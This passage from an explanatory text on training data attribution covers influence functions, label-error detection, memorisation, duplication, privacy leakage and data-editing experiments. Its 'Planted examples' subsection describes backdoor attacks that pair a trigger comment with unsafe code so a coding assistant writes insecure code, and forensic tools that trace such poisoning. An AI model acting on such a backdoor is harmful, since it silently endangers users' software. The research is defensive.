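Another part of the benchmark hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations. A method scores 1 if it ranks every unsafe example above every harmless one, and guessing scores below 0.01. LESS scored 0.70 with Pythia-1B. When Jiao and colleagues added examples in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, LESS's score fell to 0.52. The score of Wildguard, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, fell only from 0.83 to 0.82. The attribution methods had mistaken many of the refusals for unsafe examples because the two look similar. A developer who deleted everything these methods flagged would remove some of the data that teaches the model to refuse.

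These tests used the dataset's reference response as the target, rather than the response the model actually gave. When Jiao and colleagues used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses instead, the scores on two of the three unsafe datasets fell below 0.01. On one of them, gradient similarity fell from a perfect 1.000 to 0.003. This less prominent result matters more for explaining decisions, because anyone asking "why did the model write this?" is asking about the model's own response. Good results with reference responses may not carry over.

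### Taking a pattern out of the training data

Planted examples are artificial, and researchers usually add them in fine-tuning. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that uses ordinary pretraining text. They removed every sentence they could find with a certain grammatical pattern or fact, then trained one language model on the full text and another on what was left. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, so influence functions should rank those sentences highly.

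The models had the same design as GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For grammar, the test was whether a model found the correct sentence in a pair more probable than the incorrect one. These are the results for the largest amount of data, where guessing would give 50%:

| Pattern | Correct and incorrect example | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, filtered text |
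|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself / herself | 75.0% | 49.9% |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore / I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | There are few cars / There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% |
| Word order in questions | Which girls ran? / Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% |

The small drop for "there" may be due to sentences the filter missed. In a sample the researchers checked by hand, it caught 78% of the relevant sentences. The filter for questions caught only 62%, and 38% of what it removed didn't have the pattern, so the results for questions are the least certain.

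Sindlinger and colleagues kept the pairs that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. For each pair, they scored 5 million training sentences and counted how many of the top ten came from the removed set.

They ranked the sentences by *contrast*, which is a sentence's influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one. Suppose "He cut his knee" has an influence of 0.30 on the correct sentence "The boy hurt himself" and 0.28 on the incorrect "The boy hurt herself", while "He blamed himself" has 0.20 and 0.05. "He cut his knee" has more influence on the correct sentence, but "He blamed himself" has the higher contrast, 0.15 against 0.02, because the knee sentence supports both versions almost equally.

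The table gives the average share of the top ten that came from the removed sentences:

| Pattern | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% | 100% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% | Lower than K-FAC |
| Word order in questions | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% | About the same as K-FAC |

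K-FAC was the best influence method for all four patterns. BM25 got a perfect score for reflexives, but the test made this easy. The two sentences in each pair differ only in a word such as "himself", so BM25 had only that word to search for. The filter had also picked out reflexives by their word forms, so any sentence with "himself" counted as a hit. Influence functions also relied heavily on individual words. When K-FAC found a removed sentence for a reflexive, that sentence contained the same reflexive word as the test sentence over 96% of the time.

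Many of the other examples K-FAC selected were still relevant to the grammar. A sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" has no reflexive pronoun, but it teaches a model that "boy" goes with masculine words.

Ranking by contrast was essential for reflexives and negative polarity items. For questions, quantifiers and facts, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results. This helps in everyday use, where there may be no obvious wrong answer to compare with. But nobody can tell in advance which group a new case belongs to, so a contrast is worth trying whenever a sensible alternative exists.

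### Why facts were harder to trace

For facts such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, Sindlinger and colleagues removed sentences that mention both names from the training data. For rarer names, they also removed sentences that mention only one. They did this for a model trained on the general text and for another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. TrackStar was the best method, but at most 35% of its ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both names for the first model, and at most 26% for the second. BM25 did worse. When it searched with a contrast between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Germany", only the country names affected the ranking, so it ranked sentences about France alone as highly as sentences that mention both Paris and France. It improved substantially without the contrast.

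Even 26% is far better than chance. If 50 out of 5 million sentences mention both names, a random top ten would almost never include one. The rest of the list is the more interesting part. For the Wikipedia model, K-FAC's top ten consisted of the following, with some sentences in more than one row:

| Type of training sentence | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| Mentions only one of the two names | 66% |
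| Mentions both names | 19% |
| Fragment without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." | 22% |
| States the same relation with a different answer, such as "capital of" with Germany | 4–9% |
| Uses words such as "capital of" without either name | 2–13% |

Sentences with one name can have real influence, because a model trained on many mentions of "Paris" is more likely to produce it as an answer. The count includes all these sentences as misses, even though the researchers had removed some of them to make the model forget the fact. The fragments are more suspicious, because the program divides each gradient by its length. A single name makes up most of the gradient of a very short text, so a fragment gets a high score just for mentioning it.

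The test itself may also partly explain the low figures for facts. Filtering the general text made the model lose 52 facts, but it also gained 30 that the full model had got wrong. For Wikipedia, the numbers were 261 and 158. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to interference between facts. With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for example, the model can correctly give "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic. But they trained each model only once, with the sentences in a different order each time, and chance would also produce both gains and losses. If chance accounts for all the gains and an equal number of losses, more than half of the "lost" facts had nothing to do with the removed sentences, and an influence method could hardly have found their cause. Training each model with several seeds would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

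The largest model in the study had 356 million parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

### When methods disagree

Someone without enough compute to retrain a model might run several attribution methods and trust the results they agree on. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, tested how often the methods agree. They compared 12 methods on seven language models, each fine-tuned on five tasks. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, embeddings from other models, or word overlap.

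Methods agreed moderately well when they used the same kind of information, but mostly didn't otherwise. The correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. Agreement between two gradient methods therefore adds little evidence, because they may share the same mistakes. Agreement between a gradient method and a keyword search would be more surprising, but both can still be wrong.

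A keyword shortlist, like the one Grosse and colleagues used to save computation, is likely to miss many documents that a gradient method would rank highly. Schoenegger and Roth read some of the results and found that BM25, a keyword method, often matched repeated instructions and prompt templates instead of the task itself. Gradient and embedding methods more often matched examples with a similar structure, but they also grouped refusals of unsafe requests with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff.

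Schoenegger and Roth also measured how well one method's scores predict which of two documents another method ranks higher. Scores from plain gradient methods predicted a curvature-corrected method's choices well, although the average correlation between their rankings was negligible. They interpret this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the whole ranking.

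A simpler explanation is that the curvature correction may have roughly reversed the order for some questions. A ranking consists entirely of pairwise comparisons, and the formula fitted for each question can reverse a method's order. If two rankings match on half the questions and are exact opposites on the other half, the average correlation is 0 but the predictions are perfect. For an explanation, such a reversal would be a serious disagreement, because examples that support an answer would appear to work against it.

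### Fragile estimates and their causes

Doubts about influence functions arose soon after their first use in deep learning. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) examined tiny changes to the input being explained. Such a change affects only the gradient of the target in the influence formula, but the paper shows this gradient becomes more sensitive as inputs get larger. Two nearly identical photographs could therefore get different lists of influential training images.

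*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on image datasets from MNIST to the much larger ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Accuracy also depended on the test image and on *weight decay*, a training setting that keeps parameters small.

Researchers later examined whether the estimates or the tests were at fault. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) returned to models that satisfy the formula's assumptions and re-examined how researchers validate it. The objections to retraining as a test from Bae and colleagues and Mlodozeniec and colleagues also respond to these findings, but they support the mathematics more than its everyday use.

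*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measures where the errors come from in methods that follow an example's effect through the training run. It compares their estimates with the actual change in loss when one example is left out of one training step and all the later steps are replayed exactly.

The largest avoidable error comes from assuming the wrong kind of training step. Most of these methods assume that each step is the gradient times a fixed step size. Developers nearly always use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter separately. In the one-parameter model from earlier, the first example had a gradient of −8 and moved θ by 0.4. With AdamW and the same step size of 0.05, the first step would move θ by about 0.05, whether the gradient was −8 or −0.8. A method that assumes plain steps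 would give the gradient of −8 ten times as much credit as the gradient of −0.8 for the same move.

Deng and colleagues derived a version that follows AdamW's actual steps. The table shows its rank correlation with the replayed experiment, next to that of the standard version:

| Model | Standard, largest step size | AdamW version, largest step size | Standard, smallest step size | AdamW version, smallest step size |
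|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron on MNIST | 0.075 | 0.205 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| Convolutional network on MNIST | 0.015 | 0.090 | 0.526 | 0.791 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.372 | 0.734 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B on instructions | 0.156 | 0.276 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

The correction helped every time, but large steps still ruined the estimates. The method assumes that a small change has a linear effect at each step, which is less accurate for larger steps. The errors also build up over the rest of the run, so the estimates were much better for examples from late in training than for early ones. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an early example didn't matter.

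Deng and colleagues also found a way to predict, without retraining, which scores are least reliable. For small networks on MNIST, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual errors. A tool could use this method to flag doubtful scores, although nobody has shown that it works for large language models.

### Signs of failure

Some problems are visible in the results before any retraining, and fixing one can cause another. Dividing each gradient by its length stops a few examples with huge gradients from topping every list, but it also inflates the scores of very short texts, as Sindlinger and colleagues saw. It's usually still worth dividing and then checking the list for very short texts, because cosine similarity, which includes this division, beat the plain dot product in most of Jiao and colleagues' tests.

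| Sign | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Top documents share words with the answer but not its meaning | Surface word overlap | Paraphrase the question, rank by contrast with a wrong answer, or measure influence on a concept inside the model instead of on the loss |
| Top documents copy the question's format or template | Gradients that all questions of this type share | Reduce the weight of those shared parts, as TrackStar does |
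| Top documents are headings, dates or other fragments | Dividing by gradient length favours very short texts | Set a minimum length, or score longer passages |
| The same few examples top the list for unrelated questions | Outsized gradients | Divide each gradient by its length |
| A list of harmful examples includes refusals | Similar style with the opposite intent | Check the list with a safety classifier or by reading it before deleting anything |
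| No example scores highly for a fact the model clearly knows | The model learned it before the stage of training being searched | Search data from earlier stages, or use an earlier checkpoint |
| A method does well on a shortlist but badly on the full data | The shortlist was too easy | Test on all the data, with random and BM25 baselines |
| Examples from early in training all score poorly | Errors that build up over many steps, or a formula for the wrong kind of step | Match the formula to the optimizer, and confirm by retraining |
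| Removing the top examples does no more than removing random ones | A wrong attribution, or substitutes left in the data | Remove larger groups of similar examples |
| The effect appears in one retrained model but not in others | Random variation between training runs | Use more seeds, or test a larger group |

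## Tracing errors to mislabelled, duplicated and rare examples

A ranking that passes these tests identifies training examples behind a wrong decision, but someone still has to find out what, if anything, is wrong with them. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that an unusual training example may be a labelling error, a genuine but rare case, or something an attacker inserted. A bank, for example, should correct a past decision that a clerk recorded wrongly, but keep the record of an unusual applicant whom it judged correctly and perhaps look for similar records.

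### Wrong labels

*Confident learning* looks for examples where a model confidently predicts a class different from the label. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) split the data into four parts and predict each part with a model trained on the other three, so no model is used to check labels it was trained on. Models are more confident about some classes than others, so each class gets its own confidence threshold. For "dog", this is the average probability the model assigns to "dog" across images labelled "dog".

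Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for "dog" and 0.6 for "fox". If an image labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.9 for "dog", the method counts it as a mislabelled dog. If the image gets 0.7 for "dog" and 0.3 for "fox", the method does not count it as mislabelled. The model still gives "dog" the higher probability, but that probability is lower than it usually is for dogs.

To test the method, the researchers gave wrong labels to 20% or 40% of the training images in CIFAR-10. At 20%, the basic version found 86% to 88% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 70% of the images it flagged were actually mislabelled. They then removed the flagged images and retrained the model, which raised accuracy on new images from 57–61% to about 87% when 40% of the labels were wrong. The bad labels as a group had therefore caused many of the wrong decisions, since neither chance nor having less data can explain such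 a large improvement.

In ordinary data, some problems lie in the list of classes rather than in individual labels. The method flagged 645 ImageNet images labelled "projectile" as belonging under "missile", and it found that the class "maillot" (a swimsuit) appears twice. If a network confuses the two maillot classes, the duplication explains the error better than any single image. When people checked 500 flagged ImageNet images, 58% had a real problem, including overlapping classes and pictures that fit several labels.

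Test labels can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten well-known datasets, mostly in their test sets. Five people checked each flagged label selected for review, and on average 51% of these labels were wrong. The figure was 90% for the sound collection AudioSet but only 15% for MNIST, which has very few errors to find.

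"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" (Northcutt et al., 2021) estimates that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, so the label should be checked before explaining an apparent model error. On the mislabelled images, larger networks matched the original labels more often than smaller ones did, but matched the corrected labels less often. This suggests that the larger networks had learned systematic labelling errors from their training data.

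### Influence on itself

Confident learning needs only predictions. *Self-influence* uses the influence formula instead, and measures an example's effect on its own loss. The example's gradient takes the place of the target's gradient:

self-influence of *z* ≈ (1/*n*) *g*_z · H⁻¹*g*_z

In the earlier example with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the 10 has a gradient of −6, so its self-influence is ¼ × (−6)² = 9. The 1 scores 2.25 and the other two score 1 or less. A high score means the rest of the data pull the model away from the example's label. The 10 would score 9 whether it was a correct measurement or a typing error for 1.0.

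*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks the original MNIST images by self-influence. Of the top 20, 16 are mislabelled or ambiguous, such as images labelled "3" that look more like 8s.

Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, deliberately mislabelled 20% of MNIST and compared methods for finding the wrong labels. Their own method, which tests whether an example's effect stands out from the randomness of training, did about as well as TracIn. On average it beat influence functions by 3.83% and TRAK by 13.85%. Scores also depended on the order of the data. When they swapped the first two images of a "1", the high influence score of the image that had come first fell sharply.

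Self-influence, like other scores that use only the finished model, misses a wrong label that the network has fitted perfectly. TracIn may still detect it, because it also uses earlier checkpoints. Data Shapley values can detect wrong labels too, but they require far more training runs.

Language models can also learn from wrong labels. The training data of OLMo 2, for example, included mislabelled preference pairs, which are pairs of answers with the wrong one marked as better.

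### Rare cases and memorisation

An unusual example with a correct label can have the same high self-influence as a mislabelled one. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, studied both kinds of example with a *memorisation score*. This score is the model's accuracy on an example when trained with it, minus its accuracy when trained without it. Suppose 95% of networks trained with a photograph classify it correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do. Its score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. A typical photograph of a bee might score 0.01, because the model can learn to recognise it from the other bee photographs in the data.

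Feldman and Zhang measured self-influence in accuracy instead of loss, and by retraining on the random 70% samples described earlier instead of using a formula. They also tried a shortcut that retrained only the network's last layer, which cut training time by a factor of 720. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, full retraining found 18,099 images with scores above 0.25, while the shortcut found 38. The shortcut misses most of the memorisation because it happens in the earlier layers.

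About 32% of ImageNet's training images had scores of 0.3 or more. Some of these images were mislabelled, but removing them all reduced accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of images at random.

The reason is that a memorised image can be the network's only example of a rare kind. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorised training images that strongly raised the accuracy on a particular test image of the same class. They found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images. For 774 of those test images, only one training image had an effect that large. They then removed the training images in these pairs and retrained:

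| Test images | Accuracy with all training images | Accuracy after the removal |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.1% | 45.4% |

The 888 images account for nearly all of the overall fall, so the removed images had helped with those cases and almost no others. These are some of the clearest cases in which a single training example explains a decision, though some of them reflect flaws in the dataset. Where the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near-copies or from the same set of photos. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sets.

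Deleting every high-scoring example to clean a dataset will therefore make the model worse at rare cases. Feldman and Zhang warn that limiting memorisation harms under-represented groups most. If a bank's files contain only two self-employed beekeepers, both will look like outliers, and deleting them leaves the model with no similar examples to learn from before a third one applies.

### Duplicates

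Duplicating an example gives it extra votes. Suppose a bank follows the majority of the three past cases closest to a loan applicant. If these are one refusal and two approvals, the bank approves the loan. If a clerk entered the refusal twice, the three closest cases become its two copies and one approval, so the bank refuses. Deleting one copy reverses the decision. If the clerk entered the refusal three times, deleting one copy changes nothing, as with the two copies in the spam filter. It therefore makes sense to find duplicates first and score each set of copies as a single example.

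A language model is more likely to reproduce a text word for word if the text is repeated in its training data. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), researchers commonly test for word-for-word reproduction by giving the model 50 tokens from a training text and checking whether it continues with exactly the next 50.

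*Merlin* (2026) summarises the earlier findings. Removing exact duplicates cut verbatim memorisation about tenfold. Memorisation grew with the logarithm of the number of copies, so going from 10 copies to 100 added about as much as going from 1 to 10. Near-copies contributed about 0.8 times as much as exact ones, so a filter that removes only exact copies leaves much of the memorisation caused by duplication.

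Studies of naturally repeated text can't easily separate repetition from simplicity, since a model may reproduce a common sentence because it is easy to predict. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by randomly choosing which texts to insert into the pretraining data and how often, up to 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on a text's frequency relative to the size of the whole collection, so models trained on the smaller collection were better at memorising a password that appeared once. Models could also forget text that appeared early in training and was not repeated later.

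In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026), Noor, Lyu and Jiang planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times each, then gave each model the text that came before the address or number. The table shows the lowest number of repetitions they tried at which a model revealed at least half of them. Gradient clipping caps the size of each example's gradient, which limits how far one example can move the model in a single step.

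| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached by 50 | Not reached by 50 |

VaultGemma's developers had pretrained it with *differential privacy*, which formally limits how much a model can depend on any one piece of training data. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned the four models with a differentially private method, which clips the gradients and adds random noise, none of the models revealed any addresses or numbers. Performance on other tasks fell, more for some models than others. The fine-tuning also trained the models to pick out personal details from text, so models trained for other tasks may reveal less.

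Copies can be hard to find. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model that partly reproduced an Estonian medical text. The text appeared three times in the Estonian data and twice in the collection of parallel translations, and the data for other languages included translations of it.

Some of the text that language models copy appears only once in their training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) examines passages of at least 50 tokens that the language model Comma copied from its training data without any prompt. The first 50 tokens of the typical passage occurred 25 times in that data, but for 18% of the passages they occurred only once.

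A model can reproduce a text without having memorised it, because some texts are predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) recommends measuring the probability the model assigns to similar texts that were not in its training data. The probability of the reproduced text is evidence of memorisation only if it is clearly higher than that.

### Misleading regularities

Some errors come from a feature that happens to occur with a particular label, even when the training examples are correctly labelled, typical and different from one another. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the people who wrote its training examples often made a contradiction by adding "not". The classifier may learn to answer "contradiction" whenever it sees "not". Koh and Liang created a small regularity like this when they removed most of the young children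 from their hospital data.

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han et al., 2020) uses influence functions to expose such patterns. Someone can start from a wrong prediction, find the training examples that most supported it, and look for what they share. If 45 of the top 50 contain "not", compared with 30% of all examples labelled "contradiction", the word is a likely cause of the error. The comparison with the whole class matters because a word that is common throughout the class will also be common in the top 50.

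*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) lists Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2022) and Askari and colleagues (2025) as later studies that used influence functions to detect such patterns. In photographs, the shared feature may be a background, such as snow behind every husky. Such a feature could be easier to see with the method for vision models mentioned earlier, which highlights the influential regions of training images.

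This approach depends on a person noticing the pattern. It can also fail when thousands of examples carry the pattern and each has a tiny influence, because the 50 top-ranked examples may then be mostly noise. Even a clear pattern is only a hypothesis until someone changes it in the data and retrains the model.

### Planted examples

An attacker can deliberately add a misleading pattern to the training data. In a *backdoor* attack, the planted examples pair a trigger, such as a certain comment in a program, with unsafe code, so that a coding assistant writes unsafe code whenever the trigger appears. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which starts from one unsafe completion and searches for the fine-tuning files that caused it.

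CodeTracer first uses a language model, GPT-4.1 by default, to describe the unsafe behaviour in a form that doesn't depend on details such as variable names. It then compares embeddings of the unsafe code with embeddings of each function in the training files, and keeps the 500 closest files. Finally, the language model checks each of these files for the same unsafe behaviour.

In most tests of CodeTracer, Gao and colleagues planted 20 files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files on average and flagged between 25 and 72 clean ones. Those were less than 0.1% of the clean files, but 56% to 78% of the flagged files. Removing the flagged files reduced the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

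The fall in successful attacks is good evidence that the flagged files caused the behaviour as a group, but not that each file contributed, because CodeTracer never measures influence on the coding model. It would also flag a file in which an honest programmer made the same mistake. Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* notes that the three unsafe patterns in the tests are common in ordinary code, so the low rate of false alarms means little unless enough of the clean files contained those patterns. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could submit a fake report to incriminate innocent files, and suggest that a person review the reports.

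Searching by resemblance probably works well here because planted examples usually resemble one another. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), planted backdoor examples made up about 5% or less of the top ten examples from standard influence functions. A method that compares the model's internal representations and their gradients ranked only planted examples in its top ten every time. Subtler examples are harder to find. Panda and colleagues planted 50 instructions whose answers were slightly hostile to Joe Biden, and just over 60% of these instructions ranked in the top fifth of the data.

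### Telling a bad example from a hard one

Feldman and Zhang's explanation of memorisation implies that statistics alone may not distinguish a useful rare example from a mislabelled one, because neither fits the rest of the data. Confident learning, an automatic check for label errors, does make this mistake. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller show correctly labelled images that it flagged, including an "airplane" photographed from inside the cockpit and a close-up of part of an old sewing machine. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 didn't match the errors people recognised.

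An example's effect on *other* cases is more informative than its effect on itself. Here is how that might look for two photographs that both have a memorisation score of 0.75:

| Training photograph | Accuracy on similar new photographs with it | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| View from a cockpit, labelled "airplane" | 60% | 35% |
| Dog, labelled "fox" | 80% | 90% |

The cockpit view helps the network recognise other cockpit views, so it should stay in the data. The mislabelled dog image makes the network worse at recognising similar dogs. Correcting its label is better than deleting it, because the network then gains another example of a dog.

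This test needs new cases that resemble the suspicious example and whose labels someone has checked. If the example is truly rare, there may be no such cases, so a person who knows the subject has to judge the label. That judgement can also be wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found corrections that were wrong even though all five reviewers agreed on them. For a loan decision, the most reliable check is to go back to the original application.

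## Testing which properties of a dataset cause a behaviour

A mislabelled photograph or a duplicated refusal can explain a decision on its own, but most of what a language model does has no single source. If a model correctly names Paris as the capital of France, the likely explanation is a general pattern in its training data, such as "Paris" and "France" often appearing together. A list of the training pages that most influenced the answer can suggest this explanation. To test it, researchers have to change how often the two names appear together, retrain the model and see whether it still answers correctly.

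### Why counting isn't enough

Researchers began with a method that needs no retraining. They counted how often a name or a pair of names occurs in the pretraining data and compared the counts with a finished model's behaviour. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) cite a long series of such studies, from Razeghi and colleagues (2022) and Kandpal and colleagues (2023) to Merullo and colleagues (2025), and consider the link between co-occurrence and behaviour well established. Kandpal and colleagues found that models recall facts about common names better than facts about rare ones, which stay difficult even for large models.

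A correlation like this can have other causes. Web pages often mention France, Britain and Japan, and in all three the capital is also the largest city. A model that always answers with the largest city would get these capitals right without learning any of them. Famous names also differ from obscure ones in many ways at once: more pages state the fact directly, more pages imply it, and more pages are in other languages.

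Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, trained an English language model further on Persian text, after removing every Persian sentence that mentioned the people and places they planned to ask about. Among the facts the model knew in English, its Persian answers were still more accurate for names that had been common in the Persian text before the removal. This is probably because names common in Persian are often common in English too, so the model had learned more about them from English text. Someone who counted only Persian mentions would have attributed the higher accuracy to sentences the model never saw.

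Kandpal and colleagues also trained a new model from scratch after removing every document in which the key terms of a subset of factual questions appeared together. These documents made up 30% of the pretraining data. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that removing that much text also changes the frequency of other words and the mix of topics, and those changes could affect the answers too.

### A recipe for changing the data

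Nadkarni and colleagues propose a cheaper and more precise experiment, which repeats only a short stretch of the original training. It requires the training data in their original order and checkpoints that include the state of the optimizer, so they used OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. For the capital of France, it would work like this:

1. **Select test items.** Find questions that show the behaviour at a particular checkpoint. For facts, these are questions that the model got wrong at every earlier checkpoint, gets right now, and keeps getting right for some time afterwards.
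2. **Match documents.** Search the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that might have taught the model the answer, such as those that mention both "Paris" and "France".
3. **Edit them.** Replace the matching documents with unrelated ones of the same length, or change only the words that matter to the hypothesis.
4. **Retrain.** Go back to the previous checkpoint and repeat the stretch with the edited text, keeping everything else the same.
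5. **Compare.** Ask the same questions of the new model and of a model retrained on the unedited text.

The last step uses a model retrained on the unedited text as the baseline because results vary between runs even on identical data. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this variation to the way the computation runs across many processors. In one experiment, models retrained on unedited text got only 78% to 90% of the selected questions right, although the original model had got all of them right. If the researchers had compared the edited version with the original model, they would have wrongly attributed up to 22 percentage points of loss to the edits. They ran every version, edited and unedited, three to five times.

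### Facts, pronouns and exam questions

The first case study tested whether models learn facts from documents that mention both names. The facts covered 12 kinds of relation, such as capitals, citizenship and the makers of products, and each experiment targeted between 62 and 371 facts.

Replacing the documents that mentioned both names changed 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents in the stretch. Accuracy on the target facts fell, but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score from always giving the most common answer for each relation. Replacing every document that mentioned *either* name stopped the model learning the facts, but changed 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on all the other facts barely changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

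In the reverse experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues took documents containing both names from the next stretch of training and moved them earlier. The model then learned more of the facts early, but not all of them. The two names appearing together therefore only partly explains why the model knows a fact. The model may also have learned from earlier stretches, or combined documents that each contain only part of the connection.

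For the second case study, the team gave the model sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and asked which person the pronoun referred to. They measured gender bias as the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit the stereotype for a profession and pronouns that don't. They then found documents that mentioned professions for which the model was biased, and replaced the stereotypical pronouns with those of the other gender.

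The swap reduced the bias in both models, for professions stereotyped as male and as female. It changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the text, so a change in topic or in the amount of text can't explain the effect. The evidence is stronger for the smaller model, which had 82 and 91 sentence pairs for the two groups of professions. The larger model had only 29 and 18, and with 18 pairs, one changed answer moves the result by more than five percentage points.

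The third case study used multiple-choice questions, many of which don't involve two names that a program could search for. For each question, the team replaced the 1,000 documents that scored highest in a keyword search (BM25) or an embedding search. These are the average scores on the selected questions:

| Model and question set | Unedited text | Without top keyword matches | Without top embedding matches | Always giving the most common answer |
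|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% | 26.9% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% | 27.6% |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% | 25.0% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% | 26.9% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% | 27.6% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% | 25.0% |

Removing the keyword matches did more damage every time. That may be because keyword search found more relevant documents, as a check by GPT-5 suggested. But its matches were also longer, so replacing them changed 1.6 to 1.8 times as much text.

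Even after the largest drops, the models' accuracy was far above the values in the last column, so removing relevant documents doesn't always prevent learning. Adding them doesn't guarantee learning either, since moving embedding matches forward from the next stretch once lowered accuracy slightly. Moving keyword matches forward always raised it, in one case from 12% to 59%.

One reason for the partial effects is that the searches are imprecise. Across the fact and multiple-choice experiments, GPT-5 judged that only 10% to 61% of the matched documents contained enough information to answer the question, depending on the dataset and search method. For example, a page can mention Paris and France many times without including the fact that Paris is the capital.

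The experiments also cover only the first few thousand steps of training, when the models were learning most quickly. A finished model has been trained on much more text, including many more substitutes for any removed document. A property that clearly affects when a model learns a fact may therefore have little effect on whether the model has learned it by the end of training.

### Removing a fact from one language

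Oji and colleagues followed their models for much longer, through 55 to 61 billion tokens of Persian. They asked whether a model that has learned a fact in English can use it in Persian, or has to learn it again from Persian text. The models had 572 million parameters and were first trained on 187 billion tokens of English and code. The researchers tested them on 500 facts, each with one correct answer and four wrong ones that were hard to rule out. For an Iranian's place of birth, for example, the wrong answers were other major Iranian cities.

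| Persian text used for training | Share of text removed | Correct answers in Persian |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% |
| All of it | 0% | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| Without any sentence that names the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Without random sentences that name neither | 7.8% | 47.2% |

The last row is a control that many removal experiments lack. Deleting nearly as much text at random caused no drop, so the fall to 32.4% came from losing text about the subjects rather than from training on less Persian.

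Removing only the sentences that named both the subject and the answer left the model with a good deal of evidence. Oji and colleagues suspect that it learned from documents that name a person in one sentence and the city in another. A sentence-by-sentence filter can therefore miss much of the evidence it is supposed to remove.

Some knowledge transferred from English to Persian, but most facts didn't. With every sentence about the subjects removed, the model gave the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't. For the model with no Persian training, the figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the first model's larger gap can't simply mean that some questions are easier in both languages.

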